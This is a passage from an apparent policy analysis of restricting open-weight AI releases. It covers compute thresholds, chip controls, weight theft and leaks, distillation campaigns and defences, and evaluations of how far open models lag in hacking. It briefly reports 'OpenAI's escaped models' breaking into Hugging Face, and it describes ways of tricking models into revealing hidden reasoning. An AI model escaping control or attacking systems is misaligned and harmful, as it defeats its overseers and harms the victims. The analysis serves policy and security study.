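A release restriction therefore has to set its threshold at a fixed level of danger rather than at a distance from the frontier. If the developer states agreed to withhold only models within a year of the best, they could publish those same models a year later, even if no one had repaired the software the models could attack. The top-ten test in China's draft export list has the same fault.

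Limits based on training compute fail differently, because newer models can reach the same ability with less compute. GPT-5 took an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the European Union's threshold of 10^25. Eight months later DeepSeek published V4-Pro, which has almost exactly the same score on Epoch AI's index but took an estimated 9.7 × 10^24, just under the threshold. The European Commission could still designate V4-Pro by other means, but the threshold no longer covers all models of this ability. Barnett (2026) concludes in *The Closing Window* that regulators will have to keep lowering such thresholds. A limit of 10^25 would have to fall to about 10^24 to cover the same ability two years from now if g is 3, or to 10^23 if g is 10.

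Each reduction in the compute threshold would catch more harmless models and more small developers. A regulator would do better to use compute only to decide which models to test, and to base the restriction on the test results. The level of danger that justifies a restriction may also change. If banks and hospitals repair their software, a model that was dangerous in 2026 may be safe to publish in 2028. A sensible regulator would relax the restriction because of such repairs, not because a set date had passed or a model had fallen in a ranking.

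Pilz and colleagues find the performance effect somewhat reassuring, because the leaders will usually discover a dangerous ability first and can use their better models to build defences before others catch up. This works less well where a better model adds little, or where attack is much easier than defence, as may be true in biology.

Almost anyone can also afford to train some biology tools. The first version of AlphaFold took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly what one Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, performs in three days. AlphaFold is very useful in medicine, but Pilz and colleagues warn that similar specialised tools could help someone design a weapon. For tools of that size, every country with a good university is a developer state, so a restriction by two or three governments would achieve very little.

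### What DeepSeek's figures left out

DeepSeek is the case most often cited as proof that near-frontier models have become cheap. In December 2024 the company reported that training its V3 model had taken 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which would cost $5.576 million at its assumed rental price of $2 an hour. R1, the model that alarmed American investors in January 2025, was V3 with further training, which DeepSeek later said cost $294,000.

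There is little reason to doubt the arithmetic. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a plausible amount of computation for that many chip-hours. But the figure covers only one successful run. DeepSeek said it had left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes salaries, data collection, and the purchase of the chips, which DeepSeek did not rent at the assumed $2 an hour. It used a cluster of 2,048 chips, and if each cost about $30,000, together they cost about $60 million.

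The omitted experiments may be the largest cost. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs*, most of the compute that AI companies pay for is used for experiments. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, which could copy much from the leaders, still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs. Epoch AI thinks many claims about how cheap R1 was are overstated, but it estimates that R1 took about a tenth of the compute of OpenAI's o1. Its figure for o1 is little more than a guess.

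The headline figure is a fairly good estimate of what a second team would pay for computing if it already had the recipe, the data and the staff. On the same assumptions, the final run for V4-Pro would cost about $16 million. A figure in the hundreds of millions of dollars is more realistic for estimating how many countries could produce such a model from scratch, though the smaller figure is closer once the recipe is widely known.

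### What limits newcomers

A final training run on the scale of V4-Pro, or 10^25 FLOP, would take about 3,200 H100s running for 90 days. This assumes that each chip works at 40 per cent of its top speed and so does about 3 × 10^21 FLOP in that time. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, so the run would need about one in every 5,000. Jupiter, a public supercomputer in Germany with 24,000 AI chips, could complete it in about 12 days if it did no other work.

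Germany has no near-frontier developer, though, and neither do most countries with enough chips for one good training run. They mainly lack the computing power for the experiments that come before the final run. A developer has to try many ideas, and those that work in small tests often fail in large ones. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A newcomer with a few thousand chips can repeat what others have done but will find it hard to discover much for itself.

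Skilled staff are also scarce. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a study of how governments could verify a halt in AI research, estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people worldwide can contribute to frontier development. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. A government can match American salaries, but researchers also want strong colleagues and plenty of chips. This is one reason Abecassis and colleagues want middle powers to pool their efforts.

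Running costs matter less here than in business, because when a developer publishes its weights, users pay most of the cost of running the model. Abecassis and colleagues argue that countries which follow the leaders will have to keep subsidising their developers, because the leaders collect most of the revenue. But a developer that only wants to publish needs just enough money to train one good model, and doesn't have to run a business. A wealthy state that wanted prestige, or wanted to antagonise the US government, could afford that well before it could support a rival to OpenAI.

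The countries closest to joining the developer states are mostly friendly to the United States. France, South Korea and Canada are allies, and the Emirates depend on American chips. That makes it easier to bring them into an agreement, but each added member is another country that could allow a model to be released. These governments also see open models as a way to avoid depending on American companies, so they would want something in return for giving up open models.

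### Whether chip controls have to accompany release rules

The developer states can begin restricting releases without chip controls, because the US and Chinese governments can order their own companies not to release models, however many chips those companies have. Chip controls are the main way to slow countries that have not joined the restriction.

The formula for falling costs gives a rough estimate of how long controls would delay an outsider. If controls cut the outsider's compute to a tenth of what it would otherwise have, the outsider has to wait for efficiency to improve tenfold, which takes about two years if g is 3 and one year if g is 10. Cutting compute to a hundredth would double those delays. A delay of a year or two could be well worth having, but controls cannot hold an outsider below a fixed level permanently. Scher similarly thinks a halt in AI development would need restrictions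 on research as well as on chips. About half of the innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from experiments on fewer than eight H100s or their equivalent, and he knows of no way to find every cluster that small.

A tenfold cut would also be difficult to achieve. The smuggling network that Gomes describes moved at least $160 million worth of advanced chips in about seven months. At $30,000 each, that is more than 5,000 chips, enough for a training run of 10^25 FLOP. As costs fall, smaller shipments are enough. At g = 3, work that takes 3,200 H100s today would take about 100 in just over three years. At g = 10, it would take that many in a year and a half. Barnett expects that controlling AI through computing power will become infeasible at some point if efficiency keeps improving, for instance when one consumer graphics card can train a dangerous model.

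He also points out that controlling use is much harder than controlling training. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a cluster of a few. Chip controls therefore add most to a release restriction while the weights remain unpublished. Once somebody has published them, governments would have to track very small numbers of chips to stop people from using the model, which seems hopeless.

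The strongest reason to act on chips early is that governments can still find most of them. The great majority of the world's AI computing is in a fairly small number of large data centres, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading chip. Barnett thinks it would be considerably easier to track new chips as they leave the factory than to find ones already sold. He also thinks the spread of hardware is difficult to reverse, and that the spread of better algorithms is almost impossible to reverse. Recording where new chips go would cost little and would not oblige anyone to restrict them, so the developer states could start before they agree on anything else.

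Relaxing chip controls on China is the most obvious thing the United States could offer in return for a Chinese release restriction. If China joined, the two governments would want to impose chip controls on countries outside the agreement. They would have to do so together, because Huawei already supplies a small but growing share of the world's AI computing. If China sold chips freely to countries the United States refused to supply, American controls would mostly shift customers to Huawei.

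## Stolen weights, leaks and copying through a model's outputs

A country or company that cannot yet train a near-frontier model may be able to copy one through theft, a leak or distillation. How far the capability then spreads depends mainly on whether the copier publishes the copy.

### Secret copies and public ones

A spy agency that has stolen a model has good reasons to keep the theft secret. Publishing the model would give it to the agency's rivals and alert the developer, who would look for the security hole and close it. The theft could still do great harm, since the thief may well be a hostile state, but it matters little to the weak form of the proposal. The states best able to steal weights include China, whose developers are only about seven months behind anyway, and ordinary criminals would not have access to a copy that China kept secret.

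Secret copies don't always stay secret, though. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools it had obtained from the US National Security Agency. A month later, attackers used one of them to spread the WannaCry ransomware to computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but many organisations had not installed it. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for the attack. A stolen model could also leak and be used by others, and the risk grows with every agency that holds a copy.

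### Theft by outsiders

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, describes 38 ways of getting at a model's weights, from bribing staff to exploiting flaws in the software that runs the model. It defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a developer's defences could probably stop:

| Level | Attacker | Rough budget for the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | $1,000 |
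| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading spy agency on a routine operation | $10 million |
| SL5 | A leading spy agency that makes the theft a top priority | $1 billion |

RAND judged that no developer could reach SL5 with the technology of the time, and that reaching it would require help from national security agencies.

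One useful defence is to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, because the files are so large. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 2 terabytes. At 10 megabytes a second, a thief needs more than two days of uninterrupted copying. At 1 megabyte a second, the theft takes more than three weeks, which gives the developer a fair chance of noticing.

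Anthropic adopted limits of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter security standard. Anthropic described the measures as protecting the weights against non-state attackers. The standard did not cover determined state operations or sophisticated insiders, so it is closest to SL3 but falls short of it on insiders. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 recommended only SL2 for models that could significantly help someone make a biological weapon. A government ban on publishing such a model would make little sense while a criminal syndicate could steal it.

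There is no well-known case of thieves taking a leading developer's most capable model. That is weak evidence of good security, because a developer may not notice a theft and has little reason to announce one. Smaller companies have lost models. In October 2022 intruders broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, which sold an image generator, and its models were soon circulating on file-sharing networks. RAND's attack budgets may also be out of date. In July 2026 OpenAI's escaped models broke into Hugging Face, which showed that AI can now do some of the work of an attack, so one that cost a million dollars in 2024 may cost much less today.

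### Leaks by insiders and early recipients

The two best-known language model leaks both came from outsiders who had received the weights legitimately, or from people close to them. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later somebody posted them on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but within days hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops. That July, Meta openly published the weights of the next generation.

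In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was a compressed copy of an old Mistral model and blamed an overenthusiastic employee of a customer with early access. Mistral had put a watermark in the copy. Watermarks can help a developer trace a leak, but they can't reverse it.

Neither was a closely guarded frontier model, so these leaks show more about sharing weights with outsiders than about security inside the leading companies. But insiders do steal from those companies. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers while working with Chinese start-ups. He took designs and software, not weights, but someone with the right access could copy weights too.

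The risk of a leak depends more on the number of copies than on how trustworthy any one recipient is. If 20 organisations hold a model and each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one will. Lending weights to security teams, giving researchers access and running models in data centres in member states could make a release restriction more acceptable, but would add copies. A government could reduce the risk by requiring, as a condition of sharing, that those copies stay on machines the developer controls.

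### How much ability distillation transfers

In distillation, a "student" model is trained on the answers of the model being copied, the "teacher". The copier may also use the teacher to grade the student's attempts. Developers legitimately distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones.

Early results suggested that a model trained on another model's outputs learned mostly style. In March 2023, a Stanford team spent less than $600 training the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples generated with an OpenAI model. The resulting model, Alpaca, seemed to behave much like OpenAI's. Two months later, Gudibande and colleagues tested similar imitations in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Human raters liked the imitations' answers nearly as much as ChatGPT's, but on tasks that the training examples did not cover, the imitations closed little of the gap with ChatGPT.

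Reasoning models changed what can be copied through a model's outputs. They write out intermediate steps before answering, and a student model can learn from those steps how to solve a problem. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 compares two ways of training the same 32-billion-parameter model to reason. Trial and error brought it to 47 per cent on a hard mathematics competition, while training on about 800,000 examples produced with R1 brought it to 73 per cent, not far below R1's 80 per cent. But DeepSeek could use R1's full reasoning because it owned the model, and a developer copying a rival's model usually cannot see that model's full reasoning.

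How much a student model loses without that reasoning depends on the test. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes training three small models on a larger one's outputs. They solved 30 to 75 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems when trained on the full reasoning, but 4 to 6 per cent when trained on the final answers alone. This comparison probably exaggerates the loss, because training on bare answers may teach a small model to stop working problems out.

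Anthropic's own experiment suggests a smaller loss. Xu (许, 2026) reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that a student model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4 per cent on a test of repairing real software, while one trained only on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8 per cent. Hiding the reasoning therefore lowered the student's score by 8.6 percentage points. These figures do not show how much the student gained from distillation in total, because they do not include its score beforehand.

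A student model can also acquire abilities that the copier didn't ask for. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) found that distillation could help a model gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when few of the exchanges concerned those subjects. But *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) notes that distilled models often lose the safety training their teachers had. If the copier then publishes the student, anyone can use a model that has much of the teacher's ability but few of its safeguards.

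### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all said that Chinese companies were harvesting their models' outputs, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer). MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

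The numbers in Anthropic's September report are much larger. It accuses seven Chinese companies and gives counts for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
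| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Only part of the traffic in these counts was new training data. Zhipu, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Still, about 770,000 exchanges passed through one Zhipu pipeline in ten days, nearly as many as the examples DeepSeek used to train its student models on R1's outputs. Getting enough exchanges no longer seems to be the main obstacle for a large company trying to copy a model this way.

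According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models'. One of Moonshot's customers was analysing surveillance footage of a single person, and Anthropic believes this customer was probably affiliated with the Chinese army. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. Supporters of a release restriction often assume that a developer offering hosted access knows who its customers are. This case shows that the assumption can be badly wrong even when nobody copies the model.

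OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an attempt, under way by early July, to extract the hidden reasoning of the company's models. The operators manipulated the models into revealing the reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database. OpenAI said that people associated with Moonshot were behind part of the campaign, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that the company offered no hard evidence.

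Anthropic says it identified the companies from account records, including details that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders cannot check those records. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and wants tighter chip controls on them. Still, the amount of detail and similar complaints from Anthropic's American rivals make it hard to doubt that large-scale harvesting took place. There is much less evidence on how much the harvested data improved the Chinese models.

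### What the new defences achieve

In October 2026 Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that new measures had cut the data harvested by distillers by about 90 to 99 per cent. Xu describes three layers:

- New customers can no longer edit the earlier part of a conversation, a common way of tricking the model into revealing its hidden reasoning. Older Claude models also cannot read newer ones' reasoning.
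- Automatic filters look for attempts to extract reasoning. Anthropic says they wrongly block fewer than one legitimate request in a thousand.
- Accounts that keep trying face tighter limits and pay for requests the filters block. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt.

OpenAI also reported progress in its own tests, where attempts to extract reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra (O’Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*).

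A low average success rate for attackers may give less protection than it seems to. Anthropic's September report describes a company that tried more than 12,000 techniques, found a few that worked, and used those on a large scale. If 0.2 per cent of 12,000 techniques work, an attacker has 24 to choose from until the developer notices. Cutting 151 million exchanges by 90 per cent would also still leave about 15 million. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that summaries of a model's reasoning give less protection once the copier trains the student model further.

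Copiers can also move to a less protected model. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to copy hacking skills from Claude Fable 5, gave up because of its safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model. One developer's safeguards therefore do little to contain a capability that several developers sell.

These defences have a drawback for honest customers. O'Shei objects that people running AI agents need to see the reasoning, because it often gives the first sign that an agent is going wrong. Developers also lose revenue when they turn away distillers, who are paying customers, and Xu reports that Anthropic gave up a significant amount by doing so.

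### Telling distillation from independent progress

Anthropic argued in February that these Chinese companies' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes before restricting anything. The accused companies could measure this by training the same model with and without the harvested data, as DeepSeek did with R1's outputs, but they have little reason to publish the result.

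Outsiders have only indirect evidence of how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A model cannot be trained on the outputs of another model that nobody can use yet, so distillation cannot explain an ability that appears first in a Chinese model or within days of an American release. The average lag of seven months is long enough for a company to have collected data and trained on it, but it is also about what one would expect if Chinese developers were repeating published methods with fewer chips while training costs fell severalfold each year. MiniMax's quick switch to the newest Claude model shows that it valued the data, but not how much the data improved its own model.

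The October defences offer a better test. If they work, and Chinese developers had depended heavily on Claude's reasoning, their progress should slow over the next year, especially in the coding and agent skills the campaigns targeted. The result will be hard to interpret, because companies can still train on transcripts they saved or bought. In November the United States also tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, so either change could explain a slowdown.

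Inspection would provide stronger evidence. Scher lists reviews of training data and rewards for whistleblowers among the ways governments could check compliance with a ban on AI research. The same methods could reveal whether a developer had trained on a rival's outputs, but only if the developer's government let inspectors in.

### Which routes need security rules

A release restriction needs security rules against theft and leaks from the first day, since one copy on a sharing site undoes it. For the weak form, the priority is to stop the people most likely to publish or sell a model, who are mostly criminals, activists and careless or disgruntled insiders. That suggests requiring at least SL3 for any model whose publication a government forbids, with few copies and tight control over who can access them. The EU already requires developers of the most capable models to protect them against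 theft, and the United States and China could require the same in more specific terms. The strong form would need SL5, which RAND thought out of reach.

Whether the restriction can limit distillation depends more on which states have joined. All seven companies that Anthropic accused of distillation in September are Chinese, so one government could stop them all from publishing distilled models. If the rule covered any model with a dangerous ability, that government would not need to know how the model had been trained. If China did not join, the American government would be holding back its own companies' weights while Chinese companies published models trained partly on the outputs of American models.

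Distillation also helps companies in countries outside the agreement catch up, and a release rule does not bind those companies. To limit this, the developer states would need common rules for hosted access that require identity checks on heavy users, protection for hidden reasoning, and quick sharing of information about suspect accounts. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that David Sacks has suggested companies' own defences could reduce the need for government intervention. That seems too optimistic as long as a company that does nothing keeps the revenue from copiers, and copiers blocked elsewhere can move to it.

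Such rules are in tension with hosted access, one of the main things the developer states could offer other countries. Hosted access makes a release restriction easier to accept, but it also makes distillation possible. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public. Keeping the most dangerous models from the public in this way would prevent most distillation of them, but other countries would then have neither the weights nor the hosted service meant to replace them.

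## How long a restriction delays diffusion, and whom it delays

Open-weight models now take roughly four to seven months to match the hacking ability of hosted ones, even though no government forbids their release. A restriction lengthens that lag only if it binds the developers who would otherwise publish first, most of whom are Chinese. It also delays some people much more than others. A spy agency that can steal weights may hardly be delayed, while a petty criminal and a small hospital may have to wait until somebody publishes a comparable model.

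### How far open models trail in hacking

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking ability since 2023. In July 2026, it published its first estimate of how far open models lag behind hosted ones in this ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches each of two leading open models (Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro) with an earlier hosted model that performed about as well, and counts the months between their releases.

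One evaluation had 70 short tasks that tested skills such as finding vulnerabilities and breaking cryptography. The easiest suit someone with a technical background, and the hardest usually need ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out five months earlier.

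The other tests were "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. One of them, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than an even older Claude model that was not among the best models at hacking when it came out. The range of four to seven months therefore applies only to the best open model of the time.

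In internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, AISI had found lags of six to ten months, so the gap seems to have narrowed. AISI puts less weight on its cyber ranges because it has few of them and they lack the active defenders a well-protected company would have. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it did not adapt its set-up to get the most out of them.

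The July comparison came too early to show how long open developers would take to match the big jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. The first indication came from tests of Kimi K3, which AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran while the model was available only as a hosted service. They published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights.

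Kimi K3 was the best open model yet, but well behind the leading models. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks, it scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. It never reached the most serious outcome, running the attacker's own code on the target, while the best hosted models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On The Last Ones it averaged 17 steps, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the tasks in either test.

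Z.ai closed much of the remaining gap a few weeks later. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company's next model, GLM-5.3, scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench in Z.ai's own tests. CAISI had measured 57.2 per cent for Mythos Preview in July. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August, so by this measure an open model had nearly caught up in less than five months. Barry combines several tests in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and finds a somewhat longer lag.

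A lag of a few months matters more when hosted models are improving quickly. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task the best models could reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, if open models lag by four to seven months, the best hosted model can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open model can.

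Hosted models have since improved again. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a harder range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both models, with their safeguards turned off, broke into it in every completed run, while the slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra was available by September. If the usual lag holds, an open model could break into the same range between January and April 2027, which would leave governments very little time to agree on a restriction that covers it.

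### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI estimates that open models have lagged by four months on average in general ability since January 2026, up from three months in its same comparison in October 2025. Its seven-month figure for Chinese models covers the whole period since 2023. Over 2025 and 2026, open models were catching up in hacking by AISI's measure but falling slightly further behind in general ability by Epoch's.

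Lags also vary between skills. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's hacking ability matched that of a hosted model released four months earlier, but that its overall ability matched that of one released six months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored less than half as high as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. It did almost as well as Mythos Preview on school mathematics contests because both models got nearly every question right, and a test that nearly every good model has mastered will show no lag.

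In Z.ai's tests, GLM-5.3 was slightly better than Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding and confirming flaws in source code, but much worse at exploiting hardened software, scoring 54.4 per cent against 78 per cent. That is fairly good news, because defenders mainly need to find flaws, while attackers also need to exploit them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at exploits. This would make sense if the hosted models it learned from refused most requests for exploits, leaving few examples to copy.

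Public tests probably overstate how capable open models are, because developers can tune models to them. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 tests and finds that open models lag by four to six months on tests with public questions, but by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. CAISI saw a similar pattern in software engineering. On a well-known public test, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and Mythos Preview scored 90, but on CAISI's private test they scored 42 and 80 per cent. A regulator that relied on public tests might think a foreign open model had already matched the one under review, and so approve a release that added a good deal of risk.

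The lag is also easy to confuse with the gap in scores between an open model and the current leader. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the example of GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on a general index in June 2026. The first hosted model to reach that score had done so only 3.4 months earlier, but the best hosted model had already reached 60. The 3.4-month lag is more useful to a government estimating when a particular dangerous ability will become freely available. A company choosing which model to buy would care more about the nine-point gap.

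### Why the lag is not the delay

All these estimates describe what happens when developers may publish whatever they like. A restriction's delay is the extra time a person has to wait because of it. For someone who can only use models that others publish, the delay runs from the date the first open model would have appeared without the restriction to the date one appears despite it.

If the United States alone restricted releases, it would add almost no delay, because the measured lag is already the time Chinese developers take to publish a similar model.

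If China joined, people would have to wait for the next developer outside the arrangement to catch up. Mistral was about 18 months behind the leaders in early 2026. If it stayed that far behind and kept publishing its models, a joint restriction would add about 11 to 14 months to the delay. The added delay could be shorter because training is getting cheaper, or longer because Mistral and others would lose the chance to learn from published Chinese models.

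Not everyone can use a model on the day it is published. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 AI chips. Few criminals own that many, but a cloud company can rent out access to the model. Smaller models cost very little to run. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, one long attempt at a simulated network attack costs about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro does not get as far.

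### Who gains when a developer publishes

Daniel Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* offers a simple mathematical model of how long each group waits for a substitute when a developer withholds a dangerous AI model. Suppose each group finds another AI model good enough for the same purpose at a constant rate of λ a year, counting every route from theft to a foreign release. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is then e^(−λt), which shrinks towards zero as time passes.

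If the capability is worth q to the group, publishing the model at once raises the group's expected capability at time t by

q × e^(−λt)

because publication makes no difference to anyone who would have found a substitute by then anyway.

Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries, such as spy agencies and organised criminals, and 0.70 for the many ordinary organisations that defend themselves. These rates correspond to average waits of about 13 and 17 months. A year later, publication has added 0.39q to the adversaries' expected capability and 0.50q to the defenders'. If the model is equally useful to both, publishing it helps defenders more, because they would otherwise wait longer.

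This apparent case for release leaves out the people who gain most from it, opportunists who would misuse a model they could download but would never steal or train one. If they have no other source, their λ is close to zero, so publication gives them nearly the whole of q however much time has passed. There may also be a lot of them.

The same capability may also be more useful to adversaries than to defenders. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to them, so publication helps them slightly more. In another, defenders find substitutes much faster than adversaries, perhaps because they can buy hosted access, and publication adds 0.82q to the adversaries and only 0.22q to the defenders. Nobody can recall a published model if these guesses are wrong.

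Commey also scores four policies by their total benefits and harms. On his baseline figures, giving selected defenders the model first and publishing it later with safeguards scores best. Publishing it immediately with safeguards is a close second, followed by permanent hosted access and then publishing it with few safeguards. The ranking is sensitive to his assumptions. When he tried 2,048 combinations of them, immediate publication with safeguards was best in 44 per cent and permanent hosted access in 18 per cent. When he widened the ranges for the assumptions, each was best in about a third of combinations.

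All of these inputs are assumptions, as he makes clear, so the percentages don't show which policy is likely to be right. His model is more useful for checking arguments. Someone who claims that withholding an AI model hurts defenders more than attackers is assuming that attackers have faster substitutes, that the AI model is about as useful to both, and that opportunists don't matter much. The last assumption is the hardest to defend for hacking tools, because many criminals would use them if they were free.

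### Giving defenders a head start

In Commey's model early access helps defenders only if they get their protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights. If defenders finish at a rate of μ a year and publication follows after τ years, the chance that they finish in time is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The table uses his baseline rate of 0.95 for adversaries. Fast defenders take just under five months on average, also his baseline. Slow defenders take two years, which may be more realistic for a hospital with old equipment and a small IT department.

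| Time before publication | Fast defenders finish first | Slow defenders finish first |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 9% | 2% |
| Three months | 42% | 10% |
| Six months | 60% | 18% |
| One year | 70% | 26% |
| No publication | 72% | 34% |

These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that speeding up defenders helps more than lengthening the delay. Fast defenders with six months do much better than slow defenders with unlimited time. Beyond a year, extra time helps fast defenders little, because by then they have finished or the adversaries have found another model.

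Past delays have mostly been short. In 2019 OpenAI waited 264 days after announcing GPT-2 to publish the largest version, but Meta's Llama 3.1, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss were all released the day they were announced. Moonshot's eleven-day delay with Kimi K3 was far too short for most organisations to repair anything.

### One state, two states, or all of them

Commey's assumption that opportunists have no substitute for a restricted model fails when another country's developers are free to publish. A petty criminal can get a Chinese open model on the same day as a spy agency. How long opportunists wait therefore depends most on how many states join the restriction.

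The rates from different routes add up, so each new member of a restriction removes one source of substitutes. Suppose an American developer withholds a model, and take the following yearly rates, which are also only illustrative:

- Chinese developers publish a match at a rate of 2, an average wait of six months, which is in line with the measured lag.
- Developers in all other countries together publish one at a rate of 0.5.
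- Thieves or insiders post a comparable model online at a rate of 0.1.
- Sophisticated attackers also have private routes, such as theft for their own use, at a rate of 0.35. For defenders the rate is 0.1, and for opportunists it is zero.

When the United States and China both restrict releases, the totals for attackers and defenders equal Commey's baseline. The first three columns of figures show the chance that each group still has no substitute after a year. The last column shows the chance that fast defenders with early access finish before sophisticated attackers find a substitute.

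| States that restrict release | Sophisticated attackers | Defenders | Opportunists | Defenders finish first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5% | 7% | 7% | 46% |
| United States and China | 39% | 50% | 55% | 72% |
| All capable states | 64% | 82% | 90% | 85% |

The first row is close to the present situation, in which nearly everybody has a substitute within a year. China's membership makes the largest difference for both attackers and opportunists. Adding the remaining capable states is still worthwhile, especially against opportunists, whose average wait rises from 20 months to ten years. The ten-year figure is too optimistic, because it assumes that no new country becomes capable in the meantime.

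A more effective restriction also shuts out more defenders. If only the United States restricts release, defenders are barely more likely than sophisticated attackers to lack a substitute after a year. If all capable states do, defenders are 18 percentage points more likely to lack one. The more effective the restriction, the more important it is to give defenders access through vetted hosted services or copies on secure machines.

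The calculation assumes that the routes are independent and the rates are constant, and neither assumption is quite true. As training gets cheaper, a release from a new country becomes more likely each year, so the figures for later years would be worse than a constant rate implies.

### What defenders did with the first head start

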